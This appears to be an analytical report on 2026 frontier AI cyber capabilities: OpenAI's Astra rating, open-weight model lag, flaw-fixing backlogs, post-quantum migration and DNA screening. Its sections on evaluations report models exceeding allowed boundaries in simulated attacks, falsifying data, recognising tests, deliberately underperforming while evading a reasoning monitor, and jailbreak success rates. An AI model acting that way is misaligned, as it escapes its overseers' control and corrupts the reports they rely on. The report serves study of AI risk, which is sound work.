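After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it strengthened its research systems. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on August 6, after a few days of tests, that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day and paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

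On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and OpenAI restarted it on August 28. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the runs it held back longest were for future versions of Astra, so that wait mainly delayed later models. The same document confirmed on September 1 that Astra was Critical, and OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

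The company therefore took 25 days to confirm its suspicion and 27 days to release the model. The 27 days are not the length of the delay, because OpenAI had not announced a release date before August 7 and would have needed some of that time for ordinary testing.

OpenAI refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research" but doesn't say how much it spent. The only figure it gives is for monitoring, which takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. This cost continues after the pause ends, and OpenAI extended similar monitoring to customers who use Astra with software tools.

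### The evidence for calling Astra Critical

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test built from 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a description and the published fix, and tries to turn the flaw into a working attack. It gets partial credit for 16 steps and full credit if any of five attempts ends with the model running its own code. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

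OpenAI suspected that leaked answers had inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to attack the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

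Both tests start from flaws that people have already found, so neither shows whether a model meets the definition of Critical. The most direct evidence comes from longer trials in which OpenAI's experts watched Astra but could not give it ideas. Astra had the target's source code, internet access and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work. It broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then noticed that the browser they had given it lacked some of the public version's defences. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that version. On an operating system, it took under 12 hours to get from an ordinary account to full control.

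Outside results are less dramatic. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI gave the model more help and more time, which may explain why its own results were stronger. Two successes are also arguably not "many" systems. OpenAI's more cautious reading still seems right, because testing dozens more targets would have taken time, and wrongly rating the model "not Critical" would have been a worse mistake than wrongly rating it Critical.

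### How strong were the safeguards?

Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests on OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, about a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's 41%. This comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI had used attacker models to write prompts that would break its earlier models. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attackers, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

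These figures describe the model alone, without classifiers or account monitoring. If each prompt were an independent attempt, eight prompts would have about an even chance of producing at least one harmful answer. Cybersecurity was also Astra's weakest area of the five that OpenAI tested this way. On the most severe biology requests, the refusal rate rose from 10.3% to 98.2%.

OpenAI also limited access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities. Only a small group of testers could use them at launch, and approved Daybreak Blue users were to get access later. When OpenAI asked for a working demonstration that a flaw was real, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. Even with Daybreak Blue access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of cyber requests, which included work outside the programme's purpose.

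The table shows what outside testers checked before or around the release, as OpenAI reports it.

| Tester | What it checked | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Hacking ability | 86 of 226 challenges solved; none of the seven hardest |
| Four private red-teaming firms | Jailbreaks | None that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak |
| SecureBio | Biology ability and safeguards | 82.9% of requests that it wanted refused were refused (GPT-5.6 Sol: 66.2%); 95.3% of harmless ones allowed (Sol: 99%) |
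| AISI | Unprompted misbehaviour and ability to evade monitoring | In simulated cyber tests, out-of-bounds attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task |

The four firms' work is the most relevant to the threat from criminal hackers. They could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, which ordinary users cannot, so their failure to find a serious jailbreak is fairly good evidence for the safeguards. But OpenAI does not name the firms, and it set the criteria for what counted. OpenAI's own searches, part of which used about 200,000 hours of computing on A100 chips, did find new jailbreaks that helped with developing attacks. OpenAI says it addressed them before launch.

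Other testers had little time. Apollo had three days, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, partly because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested. AISI could not finish assessing how well people can monitor the model.

One of OpenAI's own experiments casts some doubt on low scores. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. This hardly affects the cyber decision, since Astra scored high there. It matters more in biology, where OpenAI relied on low scores to conclude that Astra was below Critical. The experiment does not show that Astra would hide its ability without being told to.

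### Ready, prepared in advance or delayed?

The intervals in the next table start from different kinds of event, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Model | Starting point | Public release | Interval | State of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | First signs in the previous model, February 2025 | May 22, 2025 | About three months | Built in advance |
| ChatGPT agent | Public warning, June 18, 2025 | July 17, 2025 | 29 days | Early versions already in use |
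| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Preview, May 20, 2025 | August 1, 2025 | 73 days | In place at release |
| Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | Announcement, April 7, 2026 | June 9, 2026 | 63 days | Not ready; partners only at first |
| GPT-6 Astra | "Cannot rule out" Critical, August 7, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 27 days | Extended during a slowdown |

Astra had the shortest interval even though OpenAI rated it more dangerous than any of its earlier models, probably because OpenAI was adding to safeguards it already had. It had strengthened them with each launch since February, so the work behind Astra's release took closer to seven months than to four weeks. Starting early also seems to have helped Anthropic. It began working on biology protections one model ahead and launched with them in place, but for cybersecurity it had to keep Mythos Preview from the public while it developed protections.

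Early preparation has limits because a company has to guess which ability its models will gain next. OpenAI's models went from High to suspected Critical in six months, and the higher level required protection against a second danger, the model attacking someone without being asked. OpenAI spent much of the August slowdown on that problem, which safeguards against misuse built for earlier models could not have solved.

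The companies present these cases as evidence that their policies work. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that acting early let it refine its protections before it needed them, and OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Critics reply that each company sets its own threshold, runs most of the tests and decides when its safeguards are good enough. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, written on the day Opus 4 came out, stressed that such policies were voluntary and that no binding US rules backed them. OpenAI keeps its full report on Astra's safeguards internal, partly because the details would help attackers, so outsiders have to rely on a summary.

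Competition also makes a longer delay harder to sustain. Axios reported that Anthropic had dropped an earlier commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe. A few months later, OpenAI did slow down and voluntarily told the White House. That shows a leading company can accept a delay of weeks, but none of these cases tested whether one would accept many months while its rivals kept releasing models.

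There is little sign so far that criminals have gained the strongest cyber abilities. The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November relied on cheap models and known weaknesses. But Astra had been public for only about two months by then, and investigators may not be able to tell which model, if any, an attacker used.

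## How long before downloadable models catch up?

Once a company publishes the weights of a model as capable as Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, the lead time for that level of ability ends, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies, and hosted filters and account bans don't apply to them. The copies include the model's trained refusals, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes these as often easy to reverse for anyone with the weights. The company can't patch the copies either, so any jailbreak that works on them will keep working.

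On August 14, 2026, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the Chinese company Z.ai would withhold the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Only selected security partners could use it in the meantime. Z.ai then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

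*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) compares GLM-5.3 to Anthropic's Mythos Preview because both can build complete attacks on their own. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and a roughly comparable model was available to download less than five months later. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The analysis comes from Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and other testers place GLM-5.3 somewhat further behind Mythos Preview.

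### Measuring the lag

To measure a lag, researchers take the day an open-weight model's weights came out and look back to the first closed model with at least the same score:

lag = t_open − min {tⱼ : sⱼ ≥ s_open}

Here *t_open* and *s_open* are the open model's release date and score, and *tⱼ* and *sⱼ* are those of closed model *j*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this to an index of general ability. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. No better open model appeared, so the lag grew by a day each day and was 93 days on December 3. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on December 1.

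AISI's study covers only hacking. AISI tested models on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks. Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four difficulty levels of the short tasks as the best closed models from four months before. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step network attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

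The gap between open and closed models has narrowed on AISI's tests, but this finding rests on two recent models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. At the time of the finding, no open model could match the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI thinks its figures slightly underestimate the open models because it made no special effort to draw out their full ability.

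The next open model shows how much the answer depends on what counts as catching up. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the UK and US governments' testing bodies, found that Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by July 27, less than four months after Mythos Preview became the first model of any kind to complete the attack. But K3 averaged only 17 steps, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. By average performance, the lag was five or six months. The first success matters more than the average to an attacker with the resources to keep trying.

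### Why the estimates differ

Most other estimates also fall between two and seven months. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a February 2026 model on cyber, which agrees with AISI's shorter figure. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on Epoch AI's combined index of cyber tests. On general ability, Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete.

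| Estimate | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Task length | Trend across models | About 4.4 months |
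| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on December 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 on December 3 |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they stop counting at different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a cyber score of 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The lag is six to seven months if counted from those releases to late October, when the newsletter came out. But GLM-5.3's weights had been public since about the end of August, so the lag at release was nearly two months shorter. The shorter figure is the relevant one for planning defences, because attackers could download the model as soon as its weights were public.

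The choice of test matters even more. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, and open-weight developers may do more of this. GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on the public CyberGym test two months after Fable 5 came out. But GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 multi-stage attacks designed by Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was still Irregular's best result for an open model.

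Sources disagree about how the gap between open models and the frontier has changed. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that it was widest, at nearly ten months, when DeepSeek released V3 a month earlier, and that it has since shrunk to between two and three and a half months. Dborin reports in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* that the gap is closing on a popular index, but that the average gap across 18 separate tests has stayed just under five months. It would be rash to conclude from any one of these trends that the lag will soon disappear.

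The lag between releases also differs from the lead time. Companies may reach a score privately before they release anything, as Raschka points out. Some defenders had Mythos Preview weeks before its announcement, so their lead time was longer than the release dates suggest. The gap in ability between open and closed models also depends on the pace of progress. If cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open models can.

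### Cheaper abilities and copied methods

Two forces close the gap. The cost of reaching a given ability falls, and developers copy one another's methods.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, analyse how the cost of training a model of a given ability falls as chips get cheaper and training methods get more efficient. This has two effects. The *access effect* is that more organisations can afford to train such a model. The *performance effect* is that everyone, including the richest company, gets a better model for the same money.

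Suppose it costs $1 billion today to train a model that can break into a certain kind of network, and the cost halves every eight months. After two years, a company with $125 million can train one, but a company with $1 billion can train a model that would have cost $8 billion at the start. The biggest spender stays ahead even as more companies gain the dangerous ability. These numbers are invented, but the pattern fits what Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, calls "perpetual catch-up". Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will usually discover a new danger first, so their testing and warnings matter most.

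The cost of running a model is also falling. AISI calculated that, on tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task. DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. These figures are based on the companies' list prices, which partly reflect what each chooses to charge, but they are the prices an attacker would see. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as the American models it rivalled.

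Developers can copy a model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The Decoder covers a US allegation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Claude, and suggests that this may explain why K3 was weaker at hacking than at other things. That would make sense if Claude's safeguards had blocked most of the hacking answers, leaving few for K3 to learn from. In that case, a closed model's safeguards slow developers who try to copy it as well as criminals who try to use it.

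Blocking a model's answers does little to stop a developer from copying a training method. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, where software can check whether an attack worked. Other developers already know that this kind of training works, and they can do it without access to Mythos if they have the chips, exercises and engineers.

### Adaptation or prevention?

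Because the cost falls over time, Toner argues against nonproliferation in a 2025 essay and treats the lag as time to prepare for the ability to spread, as AISI does. In the invented example, a government that wanted to stop the spread would at first have to supervise only companies that can spend $1 billion on one model. Four years later it would have to supervise anyone with about $16 million, and after six years anyone with $2 million.

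One objection is that the wait is too short to be useful. SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If that is right, a wait of four to seven months may mainly help attackers. But a short wait makes each extra month of delay more valuable without making permanent prevention any easier, and Toner accepts delay as a goal.

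Critics could also say the argument makes the spread sound more automatic than it is. Nobody can download a model until a company decides to publish it, and only a few companies can train models this good. Z.ai chose to wait two weeks and could have waited ten. But every leading company would have to agree to hold back. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Raschka's figures suggest that a ban on American releases alone would have done little by December to limit the general ability of open models, because the best Chinese open model was about three months ahead of the best American one.

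Toner's hardest cases are abilities that society cannot adapt to in time, or at all, such as help with growing a dangerous pathogen. Pilz and colleagues allow for such cases, suggesting that governments might intervene to slow the spread of particularly dangerous abilities while building defences against the rest. That seems the better position for biology. Planners also know least about how long they have in this field, since AISI warns against applying its figure for the lag in cyber abilities to other abilities.

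### Leaving the hacking out

A developer that wants to publish weights can still leave harmful material out of the training data. Unlike a filter or a refusal, this protection remains when someone downloads the model, although a user could later add the missing ability.

Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training and compared the result with a version trained without those cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

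| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (rival open model) | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, so Moonshot still released a model much better at hacking than its last one. Much of the remaining skill may come from general programming ability, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. And an attacker who found K3.1 Pro too weak could download DeepSeek's model instead.

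These scores also don't show how much extra training it would take to restore the missing skill. The best evidence on that comes from biology, where O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models from scratch on text with dual-use biology filtered out. The models were still substantially resistant to acquiring the missing knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas safeguards added after the main training had usually failed within a few dozen steps. The filtering did not measurably harm unrelated abilities.

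That result is strong but has two large limits. The models could still use the dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. They were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters, about 1/400 of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. Nobody knows whether the resistance holds at Kimi K3's scale.

There are further reasons to doubt that K3.1 Pro's cuts will last as well. Models get better at hacking through practice, and a model that programs well already has most of what it needs to start practising. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes that the model uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so the cuts were probably made there and not to the text from which the base model learned. K3's weights were also already public, so someone with enough money could give K3 the practice that Moonshot left out.

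Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can test how capable an attacker could make it. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained the company's open-weight gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It remained behind OpenAI's o3, a closed model already available to the public, and this result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. Testing a modified model is the right approach because attackers can modify the download too, although outsiders may later find better training methods.

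### What open weights are good for

Any delay also has drawbacks. An organisation that downloads a model can keep its data private, adapt the model to its own work and rely on it not to change or disappear. The government order that cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 could not have switched off a model on customers' own machines. AISI needs open weights for some of its safety research, and Chen and colleagues' agents tested their fixes for bad behaviour on small open models.

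Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, gives examples of open models meeting needs that commercial developers would have little reason to serve. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava disease on phones with no signal. Open models also put downward pressure on prices. These are good reasons to oppose a general ban. They have much less bearing on whether a company should publish its strongest hacking model as soon as it can, because a model that diagnoses cassava disease poses no threat to computer networks. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) accordingly recommends controlling specific dangerous capabilities instead of whole models.

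The argument from defence is more relevant to that decision. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's view that advanced security tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to the partners that a few closed-model companies select. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself. A volunteer who would never get through a vetting programme can use such a model the same day, without a filter that misclassifies security work as an attack. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

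But the volunteer gets the model on the same day as the attackers, because Z.ai gave its two weeks of early access only to selected partners. A longer delay before publication would help small teams only if the early users shared what they found, or if maintainers of widely used software could join the early group. Project Glasswing included some of these maintainers, and its members had found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before GLM-5.3 came out. People who depend on that software benefit from the delay even if they never use the model, provided the fixes reach them.

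## Can defences outside the model be ready in time?

People outside AI companies can also defend against misuse. Software makers can repair flaws, owners of computer systems can replace weak cryptography, and companies that make DNA can check what customers order. These defences work whichever model an attacker uses, even a downloaded copy without safeguards. Maintainers can fix a software flaw in weeks, but fixing one weakness in DNA-screening software took months, and replacing the internet's cryptography takes years.

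### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

When a researcher or a model finds a possible flaw, someone has to reproduce it, since many reports are wrong, and then tell the software's maintainers privately. The maintainers write, test and release a fix. Everyone who runs the software then has to install it, and attackers can keep using the flaw against anyone who hasn't.

By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a fix if the fix comes sooner. Anthropic described how this was working in a May 2026 update on Project Glasswing. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to fix on average, so their details would become public about 59 days after discovery. That is well within the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. (The average may be flattering. If it covers only finished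 repairs, it leaves out the slowest ones.)

Thousands of flaws at once are much harder to handle. Within about a month, Glasswing's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Some partners also fixed many flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic didn't report how many flaws the partners fixed in total, but it did report a total for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers.

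| Serious flaws in open-source projects, May 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Maintainers had fixed 14% of the 530 serious flaws, which include some that nobody had checked because some maintainers asked for reports straight away. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts flaws of every severity and puts the total fixed at 97 out of 1,596, or 6%. Maintainers had fixed only 22 of the 1,066 less serious flaws, about 2%, so they were evidently dealing with the worst ones first.

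These figures are early, because most of the 90-day periods had not run out. Anthropic also probably missed some fixes that maintainers released without announcing them. But it acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded. Several said they were short of people, and some asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

The slowest measured step was checking and reporting flaws, before maintainers could start work on them. People had checked only 28% of the flaws that the model rated as serious, and another 827 confirmed flaws had yet to be reported. Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 of the flaws already found to prove serious. If reporting the first 530 took three months, reporting 3,900 at that pace would take 22 months. The downloadable GLM-5.3 came out less than five months after Mythos Preview.

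Installing fixes can take even longer, and the Glasswing figures don't cover it. Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry worm used that flaw to disrupt hospitals across England, because many computers still lacked the fix.

Companies can fix flaws faster in code they own. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a less capable public model to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic doesn't say how serious these were, so the comparison with open-source fixes is rough. Its plausible explanation is that a company can change its own code at once, while an open-source fix has to go through private reports and busy volunteers. More computing power helps much less with this coordination than with writing fixes. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting and fixing them, and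 that many partners were already using Mythos Preview to write fixes.

The same announcement predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 arrived in less than three months, and although it is only one model, an attacker needs only one.

OpenAI has published much less about repairs. On September 1, it was still disclosing to maintainers the two previously unknown V8 flaws that Astra had found. It gave no count of flaws that early users had found or fixed. The best evidence on whether early access leads to repairs is therefore Anthropic's snapshot from May, taken before the programme expanded into fields such as power, water and healthcare.

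### Cryptography takes years to replace

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never met agree on a secret key, and lets a software maker sign an update so that users know it is genuine. Its security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind today's main methods, RSA and elliptic curves, so governments have begun moving to "post-quantum" methods based on different problems. An AI model might also find a faster solution that needs no quantum computer.

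In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither result affected systems in use.

More serious findings became public in December. On December 2, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, the US government's main cybersecurity bodies, announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no software fix can remove them,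 but they do not affect the new post-quantum standards.

The companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates, so outsiders can't calculate the lead time. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the government had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. If so, officials knew at least ten weeks before the public did. VandeHei adds that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

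Secrecy also makes it harder to decide what to replace first. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes security engineers trying to infer from official guidance which methods the findings affect. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was "broken", but nobody has confirmed this publicly, and cryptographers use the word more loosely than other people do.

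#### Should the research stop?

The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government systems, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinates with it, according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei reports a similar request but could not establish whether every company complied. The NSA disputed these reports on December 8, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. The joint statement does not mention a pause.

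The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser argues against slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She says people come to trust a cryptographic method by trying to break it and failing. She also argues that mathematical discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few AI companies, so if legitimate researchers slow down, an adversary can still find the same weakness, and defenders would learn of it later. Goldwasser does support careful disclosure, with time to assess a finding and protect systems before the details are released.

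The main counterargument is that research can itself help an adversary. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work. That is a good reason to guard the results closely, and perhaps to stop for a few weeks while a company improves its security, but it is a weaker reason for a long pause. Migration takes years and rival AI developers are months behind, so a pause long enough to protect everyone would probably last longer than the lead it was meant to preserve.

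#### The timetable

NIST, the US standards agency, began looking for post-quantum methods in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. The table shows when different organisations intend to have moved to these methods. The dates come from the joint statement, Otto (2026), *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Cybersecurity Dive, and Matishak and Martin (2026), *Feds*.

| Systems | Target date |
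|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own | First half of 2027, critical systems earlier |
| Google's own | 2029 |
| US agencies' most important systems, for agreeing keys | End of 2030 |
| US agencies' most important systems, for digital signatures | End of 2031 |
| US agencies' remaining systems | 2035 |

Anthropic and OpenAI had originally planned to finish replacing their old cryptography several years from now. A young company with modern systems can evidently speed up this work, but a government has to find old cryptography in thousands of programs and devices, some of which nobody can update, and then buy replacements. From January 1, 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods, which at least stops the problem from growing. For systems that can't switch yet, the NSA suggests longer keys as a stopgap.

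For some secrets, even the earliest of these dates is too late. An adversary can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a method exists, a danger that the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gives as a reason for the US deadlines. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this. Let *x* be the number of years that information must stay secret, *y* the years that migration takes and *z* the years until someone can break the old method. An organisation is already too late if:

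x + y > z

If a hospital must keep records secret for 20 years and needs four years to migrate to new encryption, the records are safe only if the old encryption stays unbroken for at least 24 years. Signatures are less urgent because a forger can't use a breakthrough before it happens, which may be why their deadline is a year later.

Official timetables are already changing. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan to disallow quantum-vulnerable cryptography after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). NIST published the plan on October 27. It issued a statement 37 days later (NIST, 2026) that, in Soghoian's summary, promised a more aggressive schedule. Soghoian worries that organisations will now rush. A hurried migration costs more than a planned one and can take down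 important systems, so a hospital could lose access to its records because of its own upgrade.

### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who wants to build a dangerous virus or toxin from scratch may need custom-made DNA, which specialist companies sell. Many of these companies compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. This screening can stop someone even after a model has helped them, but only if the company that receives the order screens it.

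Governments have been slow to require screening. In April 2024 the US government published a framework requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed in August without a new version. British guidance from October 2024 is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, but they must go through the EU's legislative process before they take effect.

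The screening software itself has improved faster. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., *Science*, 2025) found that the software often missed versions of dangerous proteins that AI design tools had altered. The researchers, who began the project in October 2023, reported the weakness confidentially and worked with the software's developers on fixes for about ten months. After the updates, the software flagged an average of 97% of the altered sequences that the researchers considered most likely to still function. The paper came out in October 2025.

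This is one of the better examples of an outside defence improving before an attack. Only a few groups make the main screening tools, so a single update could protect many DNA companies at once. The researchers worked on computers and never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous. But AI design tools were already freely available when the project began, so there was no lead time and the weakness stayed open during the repair.

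### What has misuse looked like so far?

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Anthropic warned in August 2025 that AI was enabling cybercrime, as The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reported. In one case Anthropic described, a criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some of more than $500,000. That November, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 targets and had breached a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Google reported the same month that Russian military hackers had used malware in Ukraine that got its commands from an AI model while it ran.

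By May 2026, an executive at the security company Forescout was calling AI tools "a standard part of the attacker toolkit", according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. In August, more than 100 companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to strengthen their defences (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Many of the signatories sell AI or security products, so their forecasts warrant more caution than their records of particular attacks.

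In November, Britain's NCSC, a government agency with less commercial interest in the matter, reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks. Those attackers relied on known weaknesses, so finding new flaws faster would not have stopped them, but installing existing fixes faster might have. Installing fixes therefore seems the more urgent problem for ordinary organisations, even though Glasswing's figures show the longest queue at an earlier step.

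These records are incomplete, because AI companies can't see what people do with downloaded weights and victims often keep quiet.

In biology, the evidence is thin. None of the five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 was an attack. It would be a mistake to find this very reassuring. Biological attacks were rare before AI, so a few quiet years are what anyone would expect even if the danger had grown. If attacks happen independently at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is:

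e^(−λt)

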